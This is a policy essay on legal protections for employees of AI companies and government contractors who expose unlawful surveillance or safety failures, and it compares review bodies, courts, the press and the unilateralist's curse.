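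In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported, partly from leaked Microsoft documents, that the Israeli signals intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. Disclosures to the press can therefore lead a company to act on something it didn't know or hadn't wanted to examine.

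### The laws for contractors' employees

An AI company that sells its model to a US agency is a federal contractor, and two laws protect contractors' employees from reprisals. Section 4701 of Title 10 covers work for the Defense Department and NASA. Section 4712 of Title 41 covers most other federal contracts in nearly the same terms.

Both protect an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law related to the contract, an abuse of authority relating to it, gross mismanagement or waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She may report to:

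- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress;
- an agency employee who oversees the contract;
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the contractor whose job includes dealing with misconduct.

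Neither list includes newspapers.

If the company punishes her, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her and cover her lost pay and legal costs. If the agency head refuses, or has issued no order 210 days after her complaint, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The company can't use a contract to take these rights away.

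These remedies are much stronger than those intelligence employees have, but both laws exclude intelligence work. They don't protect an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if her disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if she discovered the information while working on that agency's contract. Suppose a company serves both the NSA and an Army personnel office. An engineer who reports that the Army office is breaking the law is protected if she discovered this while working on the Army office's contract, but not if she discovered it while working on the NSA's.

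Section 4712 excludes intelligence work, so for that work she has to rely on section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the intelligence law that Congress extended to contractors' employees in 2018. It protects disclosures to fewer recipients, leaving out the Justice Department and members of Congress who don't sit on an intelligence committee, and she can't sue to enforce it. Section 3234 also excludes the FBI, so an engineer whose company works for the FBI's intelligence staff may have no protection under either law.

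An agency's contract with an AI company may also affect what employees can report. Suppose the Army office uses OpenAI's model to track Americans with legally purchased data. That would break the agreement's terms but perhaps no statute. Under Section 4701, abuse of authority includes an arbitrary use of authority that is inconsistent with the "successful performance" of a contract. The engineer could argue that ignoring an agreed limit on surveillance fits that definition. The argument is untested, but a company that negotiates clear limits may expand what its employees can report.

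### Four ways to expose the same searches

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California learns that officials at a government agency entered the names of 200 Americans into the company's model to search their private emails. An official admits in a message to the company's support staff that nobody obtained a court order, and no law allows the searches without one. Whether the engineer can safely report this depends on whether the agency is the Army personnel office or the NSA, and on whom she tells.

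In the first version, she has no clearance and her evidence is unclassified. She sends the message to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, because her company still tells customers that nobody may use its model for domestic surveillance. If the agency is the Army office, she would have to argue that the FTC counts as a law enforcement agency, because section 4701 doesn't list regulators. The company might also argue that the Army broke surveillance law, not a law related to the contract. She could answer that the Army broke it using the product it had bought under that contract, and her reading seems the better one. She wouldn't need the argument about the FTC if she wrote to the Defense Department's inspector general or a member of Congress instead.

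If the agency is the NSA, no federal law clearly protects her report to the FTC. She would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers reports of lawbreaking to any government agency and makes no exception for intelligence work. She would also have trade secret immunity if she reported in confidence. But if the company dismissed her and she sued, the government could claim that the evidence was a state secret. A judge allowed Klein's evidence despite that claim in 2006, but another judge might not allow hers.

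In the second version, she has a clearance and takes classified records of the searches to an inspector general through a secure channel. This is the safest of the four versions for her. If the searches were the Army office's, section 4701 protects her and she could eventually take a reprisal claim to a jury. If they were the NSA's, section 3234 forbids both the company and the agency from punishing her, but the executive branch decides whether they did. Either way, she commits no crime as long as she doesn't take the records home or show them to anyone not entitled to see them.

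She could still lose her job. Both laws allow the company to remove her if an authorized official orders it and leaves the company no choice. The agency could also suspend her clearance, which would end her work on classified projects, and courts rarely review such decisions. At a large AI company, she might move to commercial work, an option that an NSA analyst doesn't have.

In the third version, she gives a newspaper unclassified company documents, such as the support message and a billing record showing the number of searches. None of these laws protects her. The company can dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. But the Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a civil servant in the Army office from reprisals for giving the newspaper the same unclassified message, unless a statute specifically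 forbade the disclosure. Congress could reasonably want contractors to keep their customers' business private, but it's hard to see why privacy should outweigh disclosure when that business is illegal.

She also can't be sure that the documents are unclassified. The Justice Department's warning to Cohn applies to her too, because an unmarked billing record might reveal a secret programme. Section 793 of the Espionage Act may cover the record even if it isn't classified. Prosecutors would find it harder to prove that an engineer without a clearance acted willfully than that a trained official did. Klein wasn't prosecuted, which is mildly reassuring, but he gave his documents to lawyers who filed them under seal, and the decision not to prosecute him doesn't bind later prosecutors.

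In the fourth version, she has a clearance and gives the newspaper the classified records. The Espionage Act applies to her as it would to an NSA analyst, and she could not defend herself by showing that the searches were illegal. If she had gone to an inspector general first, the company and the agency couldn't punish her for that report, but they could dismiss her for the leak and revoke her clearance.

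| What the engineer does | Protection if the Army personnel office made the searches | Protection if the NSA made them | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a clearance, reports unclassified evidence to a regulator | California's section 1102.5; section 4701 if the regulator counts as law enforcement | California's section 1102.5 | Dismissal, and a lawsuit that state secrets could block |
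| With a clearance, reports to an inspector general | Section 4701, with a possible jury trial | Section 3234, without a right to sue | Loss of her clearance or removal from the contract |
| Gives unclassified company documents to a newspaper | None | None | Dismissal, a lawsuit, and charges if the documents reveal defence secrets |
| With a clearance, gives classified documents to a newspaper | None | None | Prison |

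If she told the newspaper only that she had reported a violation, without describing it, she would face less risk of criminal charges. But she would be no better protected from dismissal, and readers would have little reason to believe her.

### SB 53 and the proposed federal bill

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, would not normally help her in any of the four versions, even if her job made her a covered employee. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text from Public.Law, covers only mass casualties or enormous property damage. Reading 200 people's emails seriously violates their privacy, but it physically injures nobody and destroys no property. The model also did not act without human oversight or escape control, since officials chose every name and it did what they asked.

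The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion shouldn't apply to illegal searches, but an agency accused of illegal surveillance nearly always says it acted lawfully. The engineer would then have to argue with her employer about surveillance law before reaching the question of harm. California legislators wrote SB 53 for disasters, and she would do better to rely on section 1102.5 instead.

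Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help her more. The Senate text defines an "AI violation" to include any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the use of AI. The violation doesn't have to be her employer's, so searches by an agency that violated FISA should qualify. She wouldn't have to show that anyone was in danger or that her company had failed to respond, because those conditions are in the other part of the definition.

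The bill has no exclusion for intelligence work. An engineer whose company served the NSA could report unclassified evidence to the attorney general, a regulator or any member of Congress, and could later sue in federal court over a reprisal. This would fill the largest gap in the first version. In the second version, the bill doesn't mention inspectors general, though a court might treat one as a law enforcement agency. She could also use the bill alongside section 3234, and the bill would let her sue if her employer dismissed her for reporting to an intelligence committee.

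The bill would not protect either of the disclosures to a newspaper. Because it restricts employers, it also probably wouldn't stop the agency from suspending the employee's clearance. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect employees who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break the law. This change would help an engineer whose manager told her to make the illegal searches run faster, because the bill now protects her if she reports the order but doesn't clearly protect her if she refuses it.

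Suppose instead that the agency had bought the 200 people's location and browsing records and used the model to follow their movements. According to Amodei, it could do this legally without a warrant. The engineer could then report a violation of federal law only if the agency had broken some other rule. Otherwise, under Grassley's bill, she would have to argue that the tracking was a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security and that someone had failed to respond to it. That would be difficult if the tracking affected only privacy.

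## Who should decide whether a disclosure was justified?

In the United States the executive branch mostly decides which surveillance disclosures to tolerate. Canada leaves the question to a trial court, and Britain lets a judge consider it before publication. None of these choices is obviously right, because few people know enough about a secret programme to judge it, and those who do usually have an interest in hiding it.

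### Sagar's dilemma

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that a state needs secrets and that officials can use them to conceal wrongdoing. Citizens expect legislators and judges to prevent this, but both depend on the executive branch. Sagar (2015) explains in *Against Moral Absolutism* that presidents are reluctant to share details with Congress because its rival parties make it prone to leaks. Judges have no training in predicting the harm a disclosure would do, and they cite this as their reason for deferring to officials.

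An independent panel could settle disputes between the president and Congress over secret information. Sagar gives three reasons for doubting that it would work in *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013), a short commentary on the book:

- The panel wouldn't know enough. A president who refuses to give Congress a file may be hiding a crime, or he may be keeping delicate diplomacy from a committee member who talks too much.
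- It couldn't be objective. Nobody can measure the cost of a possible leak from Congress, so a panel member who values public participation will judge it differently from one who puts security first.
- Politicians would try to capture it. The panel would have to work in secret, so citizens couldn't tell whether they had succeeded.

Leakers need nobody's permission, so they can expose what overseers miss. But voters never authorised a leaker or an editor, even indirectly, to make decisions about national security. Reporters may also not know which other operations rely on a method they are about to reveal.

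Sagar accepts leaks only as "bitter medicine". According to the blog post *When are leaks legitimate?*, he would keep them illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. He still thinks an official can be morally justified in breaking the law to expose an abuse of public authority. He prefers officials to do so under their own names, and New Statesman (2013) reports that he worries too many anonymous leaks make politics paranoid.

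Agreeing on Sagar's moral conditions doesn't settle who should apply them, because people who use them still disagree about the result. In his review of *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), Steven Aftergood concluded that Snowden appeared to have met most or all of the conditions. Sagar concluded in 2015 that Snowden had not, because the programmes were lawful and all three branches of government had approved them. By the time his essay appeared, a federal appeals court had ruled the telephone records programme unlawful.

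### How much do overseers depend on the agency?

Aftergood, who directs a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thinks Sagar gives up on oversight too early. He points to an executive branch panel that hears appeals against classification decisions. Between 1996 and 2012 the panel overturned the agency's decision completely in 27 per cent of cases and partly in another 41 per cent. Congress has also forced the release of millions of pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, often over the agencies' objections.

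These examples show that overseers can overrule an agency once they have the documents. They are less reassuring about programmes that nobody outside the agency has heard of, because people can't ask for records they don't know exist.

Scheuerman's *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015) objects that Sagar comes close to accepting whatever powerful officials say is lawful. Scheuerman thinks Snowden was defending the separation of powers, because he wanted elected representatives and judges to exercise real oversight. The criticism of Sagar is partly unfair, since he relied on a court's approval as well as the executive's. But that court approved the telephone programme in secret after hearing only from the government, so its approval was better evidence that officials had followed a procedure than that they had read the law correctly.

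Insiders can solve part of Sagar's problem by giving overseers information the agency withholds. The 2019 complaint about President Trump's call gave Congress information the White House did not want to volunteer. An NSA analyst who reports unlawful interception would do the same for the intelligence committees. Sagar's argument is strong when overseers wait for the agency's own reports, but weaker when they regularly hear from its staff. He is still right that voters have to take a committee's word for it when it investigates in secret and announces that nothing was wrong.

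### Deciding before and judging after

A reviewer who decides before publication can prevent harm, but has to predict what harm the disclosure would cause. A court that judges a leak afterwards may know what the newspapers printed, whether the programme was lawful and whether the legislature changed it, but the court can only decide what happens to the leaker.

Hindsight is also less complete than it seems. Sagar points out that an agency has little reason to announce that it lost intelligence about a particular plot because of a leak, and terrorists won't admit they had been outwitted. Reforms that follow a leak are public, so a jury might easily learn about its benefits and hear little about the damage.

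The two decisions also need different standards. A reviewer should ask whether disclosure is the best course, since telling a committee may be better than telling a newspaper. A court should ask whether the leaker's decision was reasonable given what she knew. If an analyst had good evidence that her agency was reading lawyers' emails illegally, she shouldn't go to prison because a warrant later turned up in a file she couldn't open.

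The nine possible decision-makers have very different strengths. The entries below are rough judgments about how each usually works, and a good statute could make several work better.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence from the agency | Accountability | Speed | Ability to keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Detailed but partial | Can act alone, but depends on the agency for a career | Dismissal or prison, if identified | Immediate | Good if she reports privately, none if she publishes |
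| Agency | The fullest | None | To elected leaders, mostly in secret | Fast when it wants to be | Good |
| Inspector general | Good, with access to records | Partial, since the president can dismiss him | To the president and the legislature | Weeks | Good |
| Legislative committee | What officials and insiders tell it | Fair, but party loyalty interferes | To voters, who see little of this work | Weeks to years | Fairly good |
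| Independent commissioner | Good if the law gives access to records | High if the post is secure | To the legislature, through reports | Weeks, with a deadline | Good |
| Judge | Whatever evidence the parties produce | High | Written reasons and appeals | Months before a disclosure, years after | Good in a closed hearing |
| Jury | Whatever evidence the judge admits | High | Gives no reasons | Only after a leak | Weaker, because jurors see the evidence |
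| Press | The documents and officials' replies | High, though reporters need sources | To readers, and rarely to courts | Days to months | None once it publishes |
| Public afterwards | Only what has come out | High | To nobody | Often years | None is left to keep |

An independent commissioner, like the one proposed in Britain, is one of the better options for deciding before publication whether a disclosure is justified. But the commissioner would need secure tenure, because one whom a minister could dismiss would be little better than an inspector general. A fixed term and joint appointment by government and opposition would partly answer Sagar's fear of capture. The law could also require annual figures on how many complaints the commissioner upheld. These wouldn't show whether each decision was right, but rejecting every complaint for ten years would call for an explanation.

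An agency shouldn't judge its own conduct or be able to veto a reviewer's decision. The reviewer should still hear its evidence, because the agency may be the only one to know that a page describing illegal interception also identifies a working informant.

Under every system, the insider still decides whether to disclose, because she can go to a newspaper even if a reviewer refuses. Confidential legal advice may improve that decision. Boot describes the Dutch House for Whistleblowers, which gives such advice for free to people considering a report. A lawyer there could tell an analyst that her evidence is weak, or that she has overlooked a lawful route. This would work for classified information only if the law allowed the lawyer to see it.

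### Can courts weigh the public interest?

Boot argues that judges could apply a public interest defence if the law specified what to look for. He says the interests people share as members of the public are the conditions they need to pursue their own plans, such as the rule of law, human rights and physical safety. He gives more weight to interests that matter more to those plans. For example, if a new road would poison a country's main reservoir, clean water should take priority because people need it more than faster travel.

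Security usually outweighs privacy on this approach, because people must be alive to pursue any plans. But the sizes of the benefit and harm also matter, so a leak that greatly helps privacy and slightly harms security serves the public interest. If the benefit and the harm are about equal, Boot favours secrecy.

The judge would protect a leaker who weighed these interests wrongly, as long as the leaker actually believed that disclosure was better for the public and a reasonable person in her position could have believed it too. Someone who leaked files to impress his friends and exposed a crime by accident wouldn't qualify. Boot accepts that some people would escape punishment for leaks they shouldn't have made, but he thinks it would be worse to frighten people with real evidence into silence.

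Boot responds to doubts about judges' competence by comparing leak cases to hate speech cases, in which courts already weigh free expression against harm that is hard to measure. He also cites the law professor Heidi Kitrosser, who doubts that leak cases are more complex than the environmental, scientific and financial cases courts already handle. Judges can demand more information and appoint their own experts.

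The comparison is only partly convincing. Both sides in a pollution case can usually test the water, but in a leak case the government holds nearly all the evidence of harm, and the defendant may not be allowed to see it. A judge would need an expert with a security clearance who doesn't work for the agency, and the defence would need a way to challenge the agency's claims. Judges should then be able to decide whether a leaker's belief was reasonable. They would still struggle to rank intelligence programmes against each other, but Boot's test rarely requires that.

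George Croner, the former NSA lawyer whose essay the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published, objects that jurors would see all the classified evidence admitted at trial. He also warns that foreign governments can combine small pieces of information that look harmless on their own. These are good reasons to give the jury only a summary of the most sensitive material when that would be fair, but weaker reasons to bar the defendant from arguing the public interest at all.

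The philosopher David Estlund argues that the best evidence that a policy is acceptable is that it came from a process designed to consider whether it was just. He concludes that a junior official who substitutes her own judgment is probably making a mistake. Boot answers that people often blow the whistle because officials bypassed the process, for example when a government starts a war without asking the legislature. He adds that some wrongs, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, are obvious even to someone who has not seen all the information.

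Wrongdoing in surveillance is rarely as obvious as it was in the photographs of tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because a list of intercepted telephone numbers doesn't show why the agency chose them. Estlund's argument should make an analyst cautious about disclosing a programme that several institutions have examined. The argument is much weaker when the analyst has evidence that those institutions received false information.

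Sagar doubts that any firm basis exists for weighing security against political accountability, and Boot admits that judges have applied the public interest inconsistently. Boot thinks people usually disagree about how much harm a leak caused, which evidence can help to settle, rather than about how much security matters. He would require the government to prove that a disclosure did far more harm than the leaker foresaw.

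This would help a defendant at trial more than an insider deciding whether to leak. Before publication, the insider may not know whether a foreign target uses the method a document describes. *Protecting "National Security" Whistleblowers in the Council of Europe* (Dimitrios Kagiaros, 2015) compares a total ban on leaks, an open balancing test and protection for disclosing any wrongdoing on a fixed list. Kagiaros prefers the list, despite its faults. An analyst can at least check whether "unlawful interception" is on it.

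Boot objects that items on a list can conflict and that legislators can't foresee every new kind of wrong. Both objections are fair, but a statute could use a list to decide who may raise the defence and then let the court weigh the harm, much as Canada does. Insiders would have a clearer idea of whether they could raise the defence, and an employee who exposed a listed wrong would still have to justify publishing anything dangerous along with it.

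### The press as judge

Newspapers make the last decision before a secret becomes public, without a vote or a hearing. In a 2014 review of Glenn Greenwald's book on the Snowden disclosures, the journalist Michael Kinsley wrote, "Someone gets to decide, and that someone cannot be Glenn Greenwald," and argued that elected government must have the final say.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, disagreed. In Goldsmith (2014), *Critical Comments by Rahul Sagar on My Post on Kinsley*, he argues that secrecy needs special justification because people can't govern what they don't know about. If the government always made the final decision, it could hide the conduct that voters would reject. Sagar replies that voters can authorise secrecy, as they surely do for nuclear launch codes. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Goldsmith also accepts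 that many secrets are legitimate, and keeping launch codes secret is easy to justify.

Goldsmith describes journalists as often self-interested, biased and ignorant about national security, but he supports their role because he thinks the alternative is worse. He also argues that the public has in effect accepted that role, since neither Congress nor the president cracked down on journalists after a decade of major leaks.

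Sagar doubts this, because governments rarely explain what harm a leak did, so voters see only its benefits. He also thinks presidents avoid prosecuting reporters because media companies and campaign groups would make it too unpleasant. Goldsmith answers that intelligence agencies and defence contractors also put pressure on presidents. Neither can prove what the public would think if it knew the full harm. Toleration of the press shows that voters don't want to imprison reporters, but not that they approve of every story.

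A newspaper can learn more by asking the government for comment before it publishes. Officials can then explain that a paragraph would expose a source, or they can move people out of danger. Sagar criticises Snowden and Greenwald for trying to weaken this custom. He says that Snowden was "livid" when *The Washington Post* took legal advice about the first story, and that Greenwald then pressed *The Guardian* to publish without hearing the government out. Greenwald considers such consultation obsequious.

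The custom of consulting officials before publication is worth keeping as long as the editor remains free to refuse their requests. Officials may exaggerate the harm, but an editor can learn about it by asking them which sentence is dangerous and why.

Sagar would also create a well-funded, bipartisan watchdog to criticise rash stories in public. It could expose a newspaper that printed names for no reason. But it wouldn't have access to classified information either, so it would struggle to judge the hardest cases. If the government gave it secret briefings, readers would have to trust it as they now have to trust the intelligence committees.

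### The unilateralist's curse

When many people have access to the same secret, a wrong disclosure is more likely than the care of each individual suggests, because any one of them can reveal it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people who all want to serve the common good can each take an action without the others' agreement. Some overestimate its value and some underestimate it. If each acts on their own estimate, the action is taken whenever the most optimistic person thinks it is worthwhile.

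In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful action is beneficial. If *N* people make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 1,000 insiders know about a justified secret, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly leaking it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With ten insiders, it would be about 1 per cent.

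If every insider first had to ask an independent reviewer who mistakenly approves one in ten wrong leaks, each person's chance of causing a wrong leak would fall to 0.01 per cent, and the overall chance to about 10 per cent.

The same reviewer can block a disclosure that the public needs. If the secret is a real abuse, and each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure without a reviewer is again 63 per cent. A reviewer who wrongly blocks 30 per cent of these disclosures lowers that chance to about 50 per cent.

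In this example, the reviewer cuts the chance of an unjustified leak by about 54 percentage points and the chance of exposing the abuse by about 13. If there is one justified secret and one that hides abuse, the reviewer is worth having unless exposing the abuse matters more than about four times as much as keeping the justified secret. But a captured reviewer who blocked 90 per cent of justified disclosures would cut the chance of exposing the abuse to about 10 per cent.

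The number of reviewers matters as well, and so does whether each of them has a veto:

| Arrangement | Chance that a justified secret leaks | Chance that a real abuse comes out |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 63% | 63% |
| One reviewer | 10% | 50% |
| Two reviewers, who must both approve | 1% | 39% |
| Two reviewers, either of whom may approve | 17% | 60% |

Bostrom and colleagues note that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person then decides. A law that requires an analyst to satisfy an inspector, an agency head and a committee will protect secrets well but may keep abuses hidden. Letting her go to either a commissioner or a committee would allow more mistaken disclosures, but one captured office couldn't block her.

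All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance that an insider will leak. The calculation assumes that insiders and reviewers make mistakes independently, but one misleading briefing can fool a whole unit. It also assumes that insiders obey a refusal, which some wouldn't, and that the reviewer judges each request afresh. If one reviewer gave every insider the same answer about a secret, the two chances would fall to about 6 and 44 per cent.

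An insider can partly correct for the curse without a reviewer. If hundreds of colleagues have seen the same file and kept quiet, she should consider whether they noticed something she missed, and demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, the only person able to act should proceed whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should wait until their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the estimation error. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the problem therefore doesn't affect all decision-makers equally. But the person most confident about a leak may be the least likely to make this correction.

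Colleagues' silence is also weak evidence that they disagree with her when speaking could send them to prison, because they may agree completely and be afraid. An anonymous channel to a commissioner would help, because twenty separate complaints about one programme would be much stronger evidence than one person's guess about what the others think.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, about the Vietnam War, is a difficult case for the view that insiders should follow the majority. Most colleagues with access presumably opposed leaking the papers, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have favoured publication. But outsiders can't vote on a secret without learning it, so Ellsberg would have had to guess how they would vote, and an optimistic leaker will guess that most would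 support the leak.

They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, although people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as a reason to reject their advice. For surveillance, whether their advice is right probably depends on how strongly the law already discourages disclosure. Where a leaker faces ten years in prison and can't mention the public interest at trial, too many people may already be staying silent. The curse is a better argument for adding a trustworthy reviewer than for increasing the penalties.

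### When the secret belongs to an AI company

The main democratic objection to leaks, that the leaker overrides a decision by elected representatives, is much weaker when the secrets belong to a private company. Voters didn't choose OpenAI's managers, for example, and those managers don't decide on the public's behalf what it should know. An employee who reveals that her company hid a failed safety test may break a contract, but she doesn't overrule anyone the public elected. Legislatures do protect trade secrets, mainly so that companies can profit from their work, but that protection gives managers no general authority to hide dangers to other people.

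The argument from danger can be just as strong. A company may hold a file that explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, or the weights of a model that could write such a file. Hundreds of employees may have access, and any one of them could publish it. That would be a bad idea even if no elected government had decided to keep it secret.

Whether a disclosure was justified depends partly on whether attackers could get the same information elsewhere. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a published paper, though very few could have had the original idea. It also concludes that publication appears to help security less in AI research than in computer security, where people often publish a software flaw so that others can fix it. If an employee reveals how a model can be misused, a quick repair may not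 follow.

Suppose a safety researcher finds a prompt that reliably makes her company's model help people disable the controls at water treatment plants, and the company knows this but sells the model anyway. The public and the company's customers can judge that decision without seeing the prompt. A specialist needs the prompt to check her claim, but a newspaper has no good reason to print it. She could give the prompt to a government office with technical staff and, if the office did nothing, tell the press only that the danger existed and that the company had known. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar approach by scientific journals, which agreed to screen papers that might help people build biological weapons.

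The company's board could also act as a reviewer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions both a board and a designated government body as possible recipients of disclosures. A board can act quickly and is already entitled to the company's secrets, but it has a financial interest in the launch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees share this interest when they too benefit from a launch or a rise in the company's value. They may then withhold information from outside reviewers, especially if they also fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. Private interviews and clear permission to speak would help, but a reviewer hired by the company would still depend on it for future contracts.

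A government office avoids that conflict but needs people who understand the evidence. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and recommends adequate staff and funding, anonymous reporting, protection, financial rewards and advice for people who haven't yet decided to report. Thirty selected cases can't show how much each measure would achieve, but the need for competent staff is hard to dispute, because an office that takes six months to understand a warning about an AI model will be too late if the model goes on sale the following week.

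The press has a stronger claim to judge an AI company's conduct than to judge an intelligence operation, because no elected body has decided to keep the company's conduct secret. This does not give the press a stronger claim to publish instructions for making a weapon. If the company works for an intelligence agency, an engineer who discovers unlawful searches has to consider the agency's legitimate secrets as well as her employer's. A commissioner with access to both the agency's and the company's records would be better placed than the company's board to check her evidence.
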